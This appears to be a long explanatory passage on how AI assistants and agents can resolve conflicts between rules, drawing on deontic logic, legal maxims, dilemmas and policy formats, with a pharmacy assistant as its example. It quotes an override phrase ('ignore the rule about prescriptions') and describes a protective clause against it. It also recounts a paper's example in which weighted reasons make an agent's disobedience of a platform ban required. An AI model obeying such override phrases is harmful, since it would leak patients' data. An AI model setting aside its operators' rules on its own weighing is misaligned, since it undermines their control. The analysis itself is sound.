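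| Maxim | R1 (answer questions) against R2 (keep prescriptions secret) | R5 (may refund up to $50) against R6 (should not refund without a receipt) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher authority | R2 | R6 |
| More specific rule | No answer | No answer |
| Later rule | R1 | R5 |

A rule is more specific than another only if the other also covers all of its cases, and in both of these clashes the rules overlap only partly. R2 may look more specific than R1 because it concerns one kind of information, but it also forbids the assistant to mention a prescription to a stranger who hasn't asked anything, a case R1 doesn't cover.

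The last row gives the wrong answer in both columns. Later rules deserve priority because people who change their minds usually write a new rule and forget to delete the old one, but this reason applies only when both rules have the same author. The operator wrote the March rules, so they aren't evidence that the company has changed its mind about prescriptions.

Specificity does settle the conflict if the operator adds that the assistant MAY refund a customer without a receipt when the pharmacy sent the wrong medicine. R6 also applies to every refund the new rule allows, so the new rule prevails as an exception. Higher authority still favours R6, and it should probably decide here unless the company has let the operator make exceptions.

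The maxims can also conflict when both rules have the same author. Suppose the company wrote in January that the assistant MUST refund a customer who received the wrong medicine, and in March that it MUST NOT make refunds. Under a further legal maxim, a later general law doesn't repeal an earlier special one, because someone who drafts a general ban often hasn't thought about the special case. But the company may have banned refunds because customers falsely claimed to have received the wrong medicine, in which case it meant the ban to cover refunds for wrong medicine.

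### Specificity as a red herring

In Olson and colleagues' calculus, a ban issued in March defeats a conflicting duty imposed in January. Their program records what a speaker has said and infers what she now believes. A prohibition covers every more specific act, while "you must help cook" implies only the more general duty to cook. A later statement blocks any of these inferences that it contradicts.

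Olson and colleagues call the preference for specific rules over general ones a red herring because it never decides an outcome by itself. A ban on cooking vegetables still applies alongside "you must cook", whichever rule came first, but only because one can obey both by cooking something else.

When two statements conflict, the later one takes priority. If the speaker says "you cannot cook vegetables" and later "you must help cook vegetables", she has made an exception for helping, and cooking vegetables in other ways remains forbidden. If she says them in the opposite order, the ban cancels the duty completely, even though the duty was more specific.

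The argument depends on inheritance, as the paper acknowledges. It also needs a date for each statement, which is easy to find in a conversation but not in a system prompt, where all the rules arrive together. In the calculus, a contradictory statement blocks an inference if it is no earlier than the statement behind that inference. If the duty to refund and the ban on refunds have the same date, each blocks the other, and the program derives neither for a customer with the wrong medicine.

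For a document written as a whole, specificity seems useful for settling conflicts, because an exception overrides the general rule wherever it stands on the page. A developer could instead treat later lines as newer rules that override earlier ones, but then a document that lists the exceptions first and the general ban last would lose every exception.

The calculus also has no counterpart to *lex superior*, because it models only one source of norms. Olson and colleagues leave merging norms from different people and institutions to future work.

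### Defeasible deontic logic

The maxims say which rule to prefer but not how to reason with the preference. Defeasible logic, which Donald Nute developed in the 1980s, provides a procedure, and later logicians added obligations to it. Governatori and colleagues used a version of it for their work on permission. It has four kinds of ingredient besides plain facts:

| Ingredient | What it does | Example |
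|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Its conclusion holds whenever its condition does | S: if the caller is the patient's daughter, she is not the patient |
| Defeasible rule | It supports a conclusion that other rules can defeat | R1 and R2 |
| Defeater | It can block a conclusion but can't establish one | D: a signed consent form blocks the ban on telling the caller |
| Superiority relation | It ranks pairs of conflicting rules | R2 is superior to R1 |

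Let t stand for "the assistant tells the caller what is in the order". R1 supports Ot when the caller asks what is in the order, and R2 supports O(not t) when the caller is not the patient. To prove a conclusion, the program first has to find a rule that supports it and whose condition holds. It then checks that strict rules don't establish the opposite. Finally, it shows that every rule for the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or is inferior to a rule that supports the conclusion being proved.

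When the woman asks about her father's medicines, the proof runs as follows:

1. The caller is the patient's daughter, and she has asked what is in his order (facts).
2. She is not the patient (from 1, by S).
3. R2 supports O(not t), and its condition holds (from 2).
4. No strict rule leads to Ot.
5. The rules on the other side are R1 and D.
6. D doesn't apply, since no fact or rule shows that the father signed a consent form.
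7. R1 applies (from 1), but R2 is superior to it.
8. O(not t) (from 3, 4, 6 and 7).

The program also establishes that it can't prove Ot. R1 supports Ot, but R2 applies against Ot, and no rule supporting Ot is superior to R2. If the developer deleted R2's superiority, line 7 would fail and the program could prove neither conclusion.

Suppose the father has signed the form. Line 6 then fails, and because R2 is not superior to D, the program can no longer prove O(not t). It can't prove Ot either, because R1 is still inferior to R2 and a defeater can't make up for that. The assistant is free to answer the daughter but has no duty to, even though the only objection to answering her is gone.

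That is correct for the U-turn sign, which lets drivers turn without obliging them to. It is probably wrong for the pharmacy, where the operator wants questions answered unless there is a reason not to. The company can fix this by moving the exception into R2, which would then forbid telling "anyone but the patient or a person the patient has named in writing". With the form on file, R1 would apply instead of R2.

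### The order puzzle

In the pharmacy proof, the two rules start from facts. A chain of rules is harder, because a low-ranking rule can bring a high-ranking one into play. John Horty's *Defaults with priorities* (2007), which considers how best to use priorities in default logic, contains a puzzle about this. Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three officers:

| Officer | Rank | Order |
|---|---|---|
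| Captain | 1 | In winter, turn the heating on |
| Major | 2 | In winter, keep the window shut |
| Colonel | 3 | Whenever the heating is on, open the window |

It is winter. The corporal can obey any two of the orders, but not all three.

Horty's *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons* gives a test for sets of default rules. A rule is "triggered" if its condition follows from the facts and the set's conclusions, "conflicted" if the negation of its conclusion follows from them, and "defeated" if a stronger triggered rule supports the opposite conclusion. A rule is "binding" if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A set passes if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given that set.

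The captain's and colonel's orders pass the test as a set. Winter triggers the captain's order, and the heating triggers the colonel's. Winter also triggers the major's order, but the colonel's defeats it. The binding rules are therefore the same two we started with.

If the set contains the captain's and major's orders, the heating again triggers the colonel's order, which defeats the major's. The major's order therefore isn't binding, and the set fails. No other set passes, so the corporal should turn the heating on and open the window.

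Other procedures for settling conflicts by priority can give different results. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) compares three, called Greedy, Reduction and Optimization.

Greedy always applies the highest-ranking order that it can apply without contradiction. At the start, only the captain's and the major's conditions hold. Greedy applies the major's order first, so the window stays shut, and then the captain's, so the heating goes on. The colonel's condition now holds too, but Greedy cannot apply that order because opening the window would contradict the earlier conclusion that it stays shut.

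Reduction, which goes back to Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter, begins with a guess at the outcome, such as "heating on, window open". All three orders' conditions hold under this guess, so Reduction deletes the conditions and runs Greedy on the orders as unconditional ones. Greedy takes the colonel's order first, which opens the window, then discards the major's order because it contradicts the colonel's, and finally takes the captain's, which turns the heating on. The result matches the guess, so Reduction accepts it. The guess "heating on, window shut" produces the same three unconditional orders and the same result, which doesn't match, so Reduction rejects that guess.

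Optimization follows Jörg Hansen's work on prioritised imperatives. It goes down the ranks and keeps each order unless adding it to those already kept leads to a contradiction. It keeps the colonel's order, which requires nothing while the heating is off, and the major's order to keep the window shut. Adding the captain's order to turn on the heating would require an open window, which contradicts the major's order, so it drops the captain's. The only conclusion is that the window must stay shut.

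Each procedure thus sacrifices a different officer's order:

| Procedure | Heating | Window | Order that loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | On | Shut | The colonel's |
| Reduction | On | Open | The major's |
| Optimization | No order to turn it on | Shut | The captain's |

### Which intuition each procedure serves

Liao and colleagues link the first two procedures to two ways of measuring an argument's strength. The argument for opening the window has two steps, one from winter to heating (rank 1) and one from heating to an open window (rank 3). The argument for a shut window has one step, with rank 2.

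The "weakest link" principle gives an argument the strength of its weakest step, so the argument for opening the window has strength 1 and loses, as in Greedy. The "last link" principle counts only the final step, so the argument has strength 3 and wins, as in Reduction. Optimization builds a set of orders that the corporal can obey together, starting with the highest priority. Liao and colleagues reproduce its results by adding defeats to the weakest-link method, so that an order outside that set can't support any conclusion.

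Weakest link makes good sense for evidence but less for orders. If an unreliable witness reports what a reliable one told him, the report is no more reliable than the unreliable witness. But the colonel's order applies when the heating is on, whoever turned it on, and its authority doesn't depend on the captain's.

In a pharmacy version of the example, a branch manager writes that order confirmations MUST name the medicine. The operator, who outranks her, writes that they MUST NOT contain warnings. The company, which outranks both, writes that the assistant MUST give the warnings whenever it names a medicine. Greedy produces a confirmation that names the medicine and omits the warnings, which is the only one of the four possible combinations that the company's rule forbids.

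Under Reduction, the assistant names the medicine and gives the warnings, which breaks the operator's rule. Under Optimization, it leaves out the warnings and no longer has a duty to name the medicine, so only the branch manager's rule is set aside. This seems closest to the purpose of ranking authors, because following the branch manager's rule would force the assistant to break a higher-ranking one.

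The three procedures give different results only while the assistant can still avoid naming the medicine. Once the confirmation has named it, or the heating is on, the condition of the highest-ranking rule is met and all three procedures apply that rule. In the heating example, the corporal therefore opens the window.

The methods give different answers before the heating is on because each treats an order to turn it on as enough to make the colonel's order apply. Logicians disagree about whether this step is always sound. Without it, the colonel's order doesn't apply to the corporal until the heating is on.

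Optimization can also be too cautious. Suppose the major orders the corporal to shut the window if the heating is on, and the colonel orders him to open it if the heating is on. Optimization keeps these two orders and drops the captain's order to turn the heating on, so the corporal has no orders to carry out. Under Greedy and Reduction, he turns the heating on and obeys the colonel.

Reduction has a different weakness. It may give several answers or none. For example, a request to renew a prescription might fall under four rules, listed here from lowest to highest rank: phone the doctor; don't phone the doctor; if you phone, write a note; if you write a note, phone. Reduction accepts two answers, even though no two rules tie in rank. It accepts "phone and write a note" because the note triggers the highest-ranking rule, which requires the call. It also accepts "don't phone" because without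 a call there is no note, so the highest-ranking rule doesn't apply.

Liao and colleagues don't claim that any of the three is the right logic. They prove the link to arguments only for orderings without ties, and they note that Greedy needs much less computation on large sets of rules. A developer who chooses Greedy for speed should check whether any high-ranking rule depends on a low-ranking one, because Greedy is likely to go wrong in those cases.

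### Rules about other rules

So far the priorities have been fixed in advance. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, point out that people also argue about priorities, especially in law, and give reasons for ranking one consideration above another. Horty's default logic allows for this by letting a rule's conclusion be that one rule outranks another. The legal maxims then become rules themselves:

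1. R1 supports telling the daughter, and R2 supports not telling her.
2. The later-rule maxim supports the conclusion that R1 outranks R2.
3. The higher-authority maxim supports the conclusion that R2 outranks R1.
4. A further rule says that higher authority outranks later date.
5. Nothing opposes the rule in line 4, so the higher-authority maxim defeats the later-rule maxim.
6. R2 outranks R1, and the assistant must not tell her.

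Someone has to write the rule in line 4, and someone else can challenge it with another rule. This chain of rules has to end with an author who has the authority to settle the question. Similarly, a stipulation that MUST overrides SHOULD works only if its author has that authority.

Rules can also remove other rules from consideration, which Horty calls exclusion. In his example, a captain orders an action, a major forbids it, and a colonel orders the soldier to ignore the major. The colonel hasn't said whether to perform the action, but the captain's order takes effect because the major's no longer counts. The consent form ought to work the same way. If it excludes R2, then R1 is in force again and the assistant has to answer the daughter, whereas a defeater would only have blocked the ban.

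However, exclusion is dangerous if anybody can use it. On Horty's account, a weaker rule can exclude a stronger one, because exclusion removes the stronger rule before anyone compares their strengths. A customer who types "ignore the rule about prescriptions" would succeed if the program accepted the sentence as a rule, even one of the lowest rank. Horty tentatively suggests that a clause forbidding exclusion could protect a strong rule. The company could add a clause to R2 saying that no operator or customer can set it aside. The customer's sentence would then contradict R2, and R2 would prevail because it ranks higher.

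### Strict priority against summed weights

In all the procedures above, a higher-ranking rule prevails over any number of lower-ranking ones. Rintanen's *Lexicographic priorities in default logic* builds this into the logic by comparing whole sets of conclusions the way a dictionary orders words. In a program that adds up weights, enough low-ranking rules can outweigh a higher-ranking one.

Suppose the operator's most important rule, with a weight of 10, is that the assistant MUST reply within a minute. Three lesser rules, each with a weight of 4, cover checking the stock, giving a delivery date and writing in the customer's language. The assistant can reply in time only by breaking the lesser rules that apply.

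| Lesser rules that a quick reply breaks | Strict priority | Summed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with a total of 8 | Reply in time | Reply in time, since 8 is less than 10 |
| Three, with a total of 12 | Reply in time | Reply late, since 12 is more than 10 |

The third rule reverses the result under summed weights but makes no difference under strict priority. Most people would probably prefer the weighted result, since a prompt reply is of little use if it is in the wrong language and gives no date or stock information.

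Nair and Horty give an everyday case of the same kind. Max is invited to a relative's wedding at a bad time of year. The trouble of the trip outweighs the pleasure of seeing his aunt Olive alone or his aunt Petunia alone. But both aunts will be there, and together they make the trip worthwhile. A bare priority ordering can't explain this, because the trouble of the trip ranks above seeing either one. One could add "seeing both aunts" as a separate, higher-ranking reason, but it is implausible that this reason is unrelated to the other two.

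Adding weights isn't always right either. In another of their examples, two symptoms each suggest a disease that Drug A treats, but together they suggest a third disease that it doesn't treat. Each symptom alone is a reason to give the drug, but the two together are not a stronger reason.

Summing the weights of rules also rewards repetition. If the operator writes the same request for short replies in three places, a program that counts each copy gives it triple weight. Some rules should also hold no matter how much weight is against them. But if disclosing a prescription has a weight of 1,000 and a late reply has a weight of 1, avoiding 1,001 late replies justifies a disclosure.

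*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives each option two sums instead of one. An option's "justifying weight" is how strongly reasons support choosing it, and its "requiring weight" is how strongly they count against choosing the alternative. An option is acceptable if its justifying weight is at least as great as the alternative's requiring weight. It is required if its requiring weight is greater than the alternative's justifying weight.

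In one example, a platform bans explicit images, and an agent considers posting some openly as a protest in the interest of public health. For illustration, protesting has a justifying weight of 8 and a requiring weight of 5, while obeying has 4 and 3. Protesting is acceptable because its justifying weight (8) is at least the requiring weight of obeying (3). It is also required because its requiring weight (5) is greater than the justifying weight of obeying (4). If obeying had one more point of justifying weight, both options would be acceptable and neither would be required. That one-point change would turn something like a MUST into something like a MAY, which is a concern because somebody has to estimate the weights.

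### A robot that suspends its norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz use weights to set the penalties their cleaning robot incurs for suspending a norm. The weights are 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for protecting people from injury. At each step, the robot decides whether to keep or suspend each norm, and it looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces a penalty by 1% for each step it lies in the future.

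In one test, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will dry up within three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, and the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits.

In another scenario, there is broken glass on the floor, and a person has a one in eight chance of walking into the room at each step. Ignoring the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming it carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums the glass, damaging itself to protect the person.

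In the last test, the robot can warn her about the glass, but she is on the phone. There is an 80% chance that she will still be talking when it reaches her, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 0.8 × 0.99 × 5 = 3.96. The robot then leaves the glass in place permanently, which adds a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is still less than 200, so the robot interrupts her.

A strict order that put people first, then the robot, then manners and then cleaning would lead to the same three decisions, partly because future violations are discounted. With the discount, the total penalty for a dirty room can't exceed 100, however long it stays dirty, so dirt alone can never outweigh damage to the robot. With a discount factor of 0.999, the limit would be 1,000. Warning the woman and leaving the glass would then carry a penalty of about 1,004, and the robot would vacuum up the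 glass and damage itself instead, even though no norm or weight had changed. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less.

The method also has practical limits, because the robot needs the probability of each event in advance and the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. At each step, four norms give 16 combinations of norms to keep or suspend, and 20 norms give more than a million.

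Kasenberg and Scheutz also describe a mixture of the two approaches, though their robot uses only weights. In the mixture, classes of norms have a strict order, like the tiers of weak constraints, and weights decide only between norms in the same class. The pharmacy could put R2 in the highest class, so that no number of late replies would outweigh it, and put the rules about speed, language and delivery dates together in a lower one. R4 is harder to place. A missing warning about a dry mouth belongs in the lower class with the delivery dates, but a missing warning about internal bleeding is too serious for that class, so the company would have to split R4 into two rules.

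## Conflicts that priorities leave open

A customer without a receipt complains about a $30 item and will accept nothing but a full refund. Under R6, the assistant should not give the refund, and under R7, it should settle the complaint in this conversation. The company wrote both rules at the same time and gave them the same level, so level, rank and date don't determine which rule to follow. Specificity doesn't either, because each rule covers cases that the other doesn't. The only remaining basis for choosing is weight, but the company never said how much either rule matters.

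### Ties and small improvements

The two rules may be tied, so that refunding the customer is exactly as good as refusing, or the two choices may be impossible to compare. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an example that separates these cases. Someone can become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the careers were equally good, any improvement to the legal one would make it the better choice. But a slightly better legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the two weren't tied.

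The same test works for the refund. Suppose the pharmacy's bank charges 20 cents for each refund and then drops the fee:

1. A refund with the fee is neither better nor worse than refusing.
2. A refund without the fee is better than a refund with it.
3. A refund without the fee is still not better than refusing.
4. If a refund with the fee were exactly as good as refusing, a refund without it would be better than refusing (from 2).
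5. So a refund with the fee and refusing are not equally good (from 3 and 4).

The argument depends mostly on line 3, which seems right. A manager who couldn't decide between deterring fraud and satisfying a customer wouldn't make up her mind over 20 cents.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Not everyone accepts the argument that such options exist. Some philosophers think one option is better and we just don't know which. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair. Ruth Chang thinks such options can be compared because they stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". Boot agrees with Raz that they can't be compared.

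The dispute matters to a developer because the assistant should try to get more information if the manager merely lacks it, but no amount of information helps if the choices really are incomparable. On all these views, though, it is a mistake to give both rules a weight of 5 just because nobody can rank them. The program would then treat every such case as a tie, and the bank's fee would determine whether customers get refunds.

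### Four answers

The two rules conflict only if neither is a valid reason to depart from the other, since otherwise the assistant could follow either. There are four common answers to what the assistant has to do when they conflict.

- **Sceptical:** Neither rule binds in this case.
- **Credulous:** The assistant may choose either rule, and the one it chooses binds.
- **Disjunctive:** The assistant has a single duty, which is to follow one rule or the other.
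- **Dilemma:** Both rules bind, and the assistant will break one of them.

They are easiest to tell apart if the assistant can also refund half the money. The customer would take the $15 and keep complaining, so a half refund departs from R6 without achieving the purpose of R7.

| Reply | Sceptical | Credulous | Disjunctive | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $30 | No breach | No breach, if it chose R7 | No breach | Breaks R6 |
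| Refund nothing | No breach | No breach, if it chose R6 | No breach | Breaks R7 |
| Refund $15 | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breaks both |

Defeasible deontic logic gives the sceptical answer when the superiority relation doesn't rank the two rules. The advantage of this answer is that the program never asserts a duty when there is an equally good argument against it. But it also doesn't rule out the $15 refund, the one reply that neither rule supports.

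*Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo and Pozzato, 2024) describes a family of logics that take the credulous approach. An agent with conflicting orders picks as large a set as it can obey together, and is free to decide which orders to include. This gives the assistant a definite duty to plan around. But it chooses again in each conversation, so it may refund one customer and refuse another in the same situation, and customers would soon learn to close the chat and try again.

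The disjunctive answer includes only the obligations that follow from both choices. Let s stand for "the assistant settles the complaint" and r for "the assistant makes a refund". If R7 binds, the assistant should bring about s and therefore, by inheritance, "s or not r". If R6 binds, it should bring about "not r", and the same disjunction follows. So under either rule, the assistant should settle the complaint or make no refund.

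People ordinarily think about some choices this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of someone who can afford a meaningful gift to only one of several deserving charities. Few of us would say that the donor does wrong whichever one she picks. The answer is less useful when there is no third option. If the pharmacy's system allowed only full refunds, the assistant would satisfy "s or not r" whatever it did, so the duty would give it no guidance.

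### What is left after a dilemma

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a conflict between moral requirements is a genuine dilemma only if neither requirement overrides the other. The encyclopedia's hardest example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, both will die. Choosing the stronger rule can't settle the conflict, because the same rule requires her to save each child.

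Opponents of dilemmas give the disjunctive answer here too. They say that Sophie ought to save one child or the other, and that she does no wrong if she saves one. Many people feel that this leaves something out. Nair (2015), in *Moral dilemmas*, sets out an argument that turns the feeling into a proof:

1. It is appropriate to feel guilty only if one ought to have acted differently.
2. In some hard choices, guilt is appropriate whatever one does.
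3. So in those choices one ought to have acted differently, whatever one did.

Bernard Williams drew attention to this kind of regret in 1965. A person who acts on one of two conflicting duties may still regret not fulfilling the other, and she may try to make amends to whoever lost out. Philosophers call this moral residue, and nothing like it remains when she gives up one of two conflicting beliefs.

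Ostinelli (2009) replies in *I dilemmi morali e il significato del rincrescimento* that regret isn't enough to establish a dilemma. An example from Williams's own later work seems to support this. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible, and we would think less of him if he didn't, but he did nothing wrong. Line 2 therefore has to refer to guilt, not just regret, and anybody who doubts that there are dilemmas will doubt that guilt is appropriate.

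How much this matters depends on what a breach involves. For Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, a genuine dilemma is one in which whatever the agent does deserves blame or guilt. He points out that the issue matters less if calling an act wrong implies less. A company can say that its assistant departed from R6 or R7 without blaming anybody, so it can accept a "dilemma" between two SHOULDs with little difficulty.

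The company can also adopt the practical part of Williams's idea without deciding whether regret proves anything. If the assistant refuses the refund, it owes the customer an explanation, and someone should follow up his complaint. If it makes the refund, it should record that there was no receipt. The company can write both as contrary-to-duty rules, which apply once the assistant has departed from another rule. Under the sceptical answer, the assistant would not have departed from any rule, so these rules would not apply. That is a good reason for the company to reject the sceptical answer.

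Ruth Barcan Marcus drew a different lesson in 1980. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can always obey all of them. R6 and R7 pass this test, since there could be a world where every customer keeps the receipt. A dilemma therefore doesn't show that the rules are inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is little comfort to someone caught in a dilemma, but Marcus thought it means we ought to arrange our lives and institutions so that fewer arise. The company could, for example, let the assistant accept the pharmacy's own record of a sale in place of a receipt, which would prevent most clashes between R6 and R7.

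### When the doubt spreads to other rules

An unresolved conflict can also affect rules that have nothing to do with the original disagreement. Suppose the operator withdraws R5, so that no rule expressly allows refunds, and the company adds two rules:

- R10: If a refund is permitted, the assistant MUST pass the request to a pharmacist.
- R11: If a refund is permitted, the manager MUST discipline any employee who refuses it.

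Both depend on whether the refund is permitted, and R6 and R7 leave that open. Governatori and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, call an act deontically ambiguous when one chain of rules supports an obligation to do it, another supports a prohibition, and no priority decides between them. Treating R6 and R7 as defeasible duties, a program could reason as follows:

1. R7 supports Or, R6 supports O(not r), and neither rule is superior.
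2. The program can't prove either conclusion.
3. Since it can't prove a prohibition, the refund is weakly permitted.
4. R10 and R11 both apply.

This is ambiguity blocking, in which the doubt stops at line 2 and the program treats the failure to prove a prohibition as settled when it applies other rules. Under ambiguity propagation, the doubt carries over. A rule still supports the prohibition and nothing has defeated it, so the program doesn't derive the permission in line 3, and neither R10 nor R11 applies.

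Blocking seems right for R10, because letting a pharmacist look at an unclear case is little trouble. It is plainly wrong for R11. An employee who followed R6 would face discipline because the company's own rules were unclear.

Governatori and Rotolo argue that law needs both treatments for much the same reason. In one of their examples, two equally reliable pieces of evidence conflict over whether the accused was responsible. The court should use blocking and find him not guilty, because nobody has proved that he was responsible and the law presumes innocence. A second rule entitles anyone wrongly accused to compensation. If the program uses blocking here too, the "not guilty" finding triggers the payment, although the evidence never showed that the accusation was wrong. The doubt about his responsibility should instead propagate to the compensation, so that the program does not award it.

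Their main case comes from 2019, when the rescue ship Sea Watch 3 entered the port of Lampedusa against an Italian government ban. The captain, Carola Rackete, said the law of the sea required her to. A judge later agreed that this law prevailed over the ban, but Governatori and Rotolo suppose that nothing settles which law is stronger. They then imagine a third law, which makes it a crime for an official to force a crew to carry out a rescue when the crew is permitted to refrain. With blocking, the program can't prove a duty to rescue, so it concludes that the crew may refrain and that the official should go to prison.

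That conflicts with the principle of criminal law that doubts should favour the accused. The weak permission rests on another principle, "no crime without a law", which allows whatever the criminal law doesn't forbid. But here somebody else's punishment depends on the permission. Governatori and Rotolo call such a weak permission "afflictive" and don't let the program derive it. The program can still derive weak permissions that aren't needed for a punishment.

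Their logic lets an author attach a standard of proof to each condition of a rule. For R11, the company could require a permission that survives propagation, while for R10 it could accept one derived by blocking. An express permission that overrides R6 would meet both standards, because it wouldn't depend on the unresolved conflict. In the rescue example, a rule that lets crews refrain from a rescue during a storm is such a permission, and an official who forced a rescue in a storm would be guilty after all.

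### Recording the conflict

Robaldo and Pozzato are concerned that most logics that tolerate conflicts treat a conflict as just another consistent formula, so nothing draws attention to it. They want software to report conflicts to legislators, who can then repair the law.

Their example is a building with one rule that people must leave if there is a fire inside and another that they must stay if there is a sandstorm outside. If both happen at once, everyone in the building will break a rule, so the rules need to be changed. This conflict is unfortunate but not illogical, unlike the contradiction "John left and John didn't leave". If a database contains that contradiction, somebody has made a mistake or lied, and the data needs to be corrected.

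They built an ontology, a shared vocabulary with rules for drawing conclusions, in RDF, a standard format that stores facts as short statements with a subject, a property and an object. A program applies the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. For the pharmacy it would work roughly like this:

1. R7 makes the refund obligatory, and the program adds that it is permitted.
2. R6 makes the refund forbidden, and the program adds that it is not permitted.
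3. The program links the two statements with the property "is-in-conflict-with".
4. It continues with the customer's other requests.

Taken literally, "permitted" and "not permitted" contradict each other, and in classical logic every statement would follow from them, as in the explosion proof. The ontology avoids this because it has no rule that turns "p" into "p or q" for an arbitrary q. Robaldo and Pozzato also had a practical reason to leave that rule out, because a program that applied it would keep adding statements forever. The ontology still gives the right result for the damaged medicine. If the assistant must refund or replace the medicine and must not refund it, then the assistant must replace it.

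The ontology also records when circumstances make a breach unavoidable. In one example, the law bans cash payments, but a parking meter in Sketty, Wales, accepts only cash. The program records that anyone who pays there necessarily violates the ban. Robaldo and Pozzato think a driver in this position shouldn't face a penalty.

The ontology has no priorities, so it would record a conflict between R1 and R2 even though the company outranks the operator. It also doesn't handle time. It finds conflicts only for particular individuals, because a general rule produces an obligation only when somebody meets its conditions. To discover that R6 and R7 can conflict, the company would have to invent a customer who has no receipt and insists on a refund, and it would probably do that only if it already suspected the conflict.

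### Choosing, doing nothing or asking

When a system finds a conflict it can't resolve, it can choose a side, do nothing or ask a person. Doing nothing seems cautious, and OpenAI's Model Spec makes it the default when two root principles conflict. This makes sense for most root principles because they are prohibitions, and doing nothing doesn't break a prohibition. But doing nothing does break a MUST that requires an act. In the burning building, a person who stays because he can't decide breaks the rule that he must leave.

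Suppose the company writes that the assistant MUST reserve a replacement on the same day for any customer whose medicine was missing. Two customers report the same missing medicine, and the pharmacy has one pack left and closes in an hour.

| Response | Breaches of the MUST |
|---|---|
| Reserve the pack for one customer | One |
| Do nothing | Two |
| Ask a pharmacist, who answers before closing time | One |
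| Ask a pharmacist, who doesn't answer in time | Two |

Doing nothing is the worst response, as it was for Sophie. Asking is better than choosing at random if the pharmacist can find out which patient needs the medicine more urgently. But an assistant that waits indefinitely for an answer ends up doing nothing, so it needs a deadline after which it reserves the pack for one of the patients.

In the refund case, doing nothing isn't neutral either, because it means keeping the money and so following R6. But it is easy to reverse, since the pharmacy can still pay the customer tomorrow, while it would struggle to get $30 back from him. The assistant should therefore withhold the refund for now and bring a pharmacist into the chat. If she decides quickly, the complaint may still be settled in the first conversation. The company should then turn her decision into an exception to R6 or R7, so that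 the assistant doesn't have to ask again when the next customer arrives without a receipt.

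## Formats and policy engines that encode the levels

Suppose a pharmacist decides that a record of the sale in the pharmacy's own system can replace a receipt. The company can add that exception to R6 with a sentence in the prompt. But if it wants a program to check each refund before it is paid, which would regiment the rule, it has to write R6 in a format that the program can evaluate. Such a format allows only a fixed set of rule types, so anything that doesn't fit has to be rewritten as one of them or left out.

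### What the formats can express

Some formats exist mainly to publish rules. OASIS maintains LegalRuleML, a markup language for laws and contracts. It divides rules into strict rules, defeasible rules and defeaters, a division taken from defeasible deontic logic. Rule writers can also list duties in order, so that each takes effect if the one before it is broken. The web consortium W3C maintains the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), which began with licences for digital content. An ODRL policy consists of permissions, prohibitions and duties.

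Some policy engines make decisions while a system runs. In OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an engine evaluates the rules, and a gatekeeper guarding a resource carries out the engine's decision. Each rule has the effect Permit or Deny, and a decision can come with obligations or advice for the gatekeeper. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes AgenticRei, which does similar work for AI agents. Its logic engine runs outside the language model and checks the agent's tool calls and messages to other agents.

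SLEEC, short for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural", is for checking rules before an agent is deployed. Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues developed it for robots such as a firefighting drone (*Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, 2023). MONIR is for checking a design against a technical standard, often when some evidence is missing. Yang, Wu and Ji place it between the text of the standard and an answer set program (*A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning*, 2026).

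| | LegalRuleML | ODRL | XACML 3.0 | SLEEC | AgenticRei | MONIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Yes | Yes | Only with a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prohibition | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a set time | Yes | Yes |
| Permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by silence | Yes | Yes |
| Separate SHOULD | No | No | No, but has advice | No | No | Yes |
| Exceptions | One rule overrides another | Conditions on a rule | Conditions on a rule | "Unless" clauses | Dispensations | Exemptions |
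| Repair duties | Yes | Yes | No | After a missed deadline | Duties after an action | Yes |
| Conflict setting | Priorities between rules | Permission wins, prohibition wins, or policy void | Choice of combining algorithm | None, but a check beforehand | Policies about policies | Reports conflicts by seriousness |

### What encoders do with a SHOULD

Only MONIR has a separate SHOULD. LegalRuleML comes close, since an obligation in a defeasible rule matches the reading of SHOULD as a duty that something else can defeat. But lawyers write most rules as defeasible, including strict-sounding ones with exceptions, so marking a rule as defeasible doesn't identify it as a recommendation.

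An encoder with a SHOULD and no place to put it can raise it to an obligation, turn it into advice or drop it. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, raise it. Their program learns norms from English sentences and sorts them into the three traditional categories:

| Words in the sentence | Category |
|---|---|
| "Ought to", "should", "must", or a bare command such as "Sit in church" | Obligatory |
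| "Can", "may" | Optional |
| "Should not", "must not", "cannot", "do not" | Impermissible |

They credit these categories to McNamara, whose own logic keeps "must" and "ought" apart.

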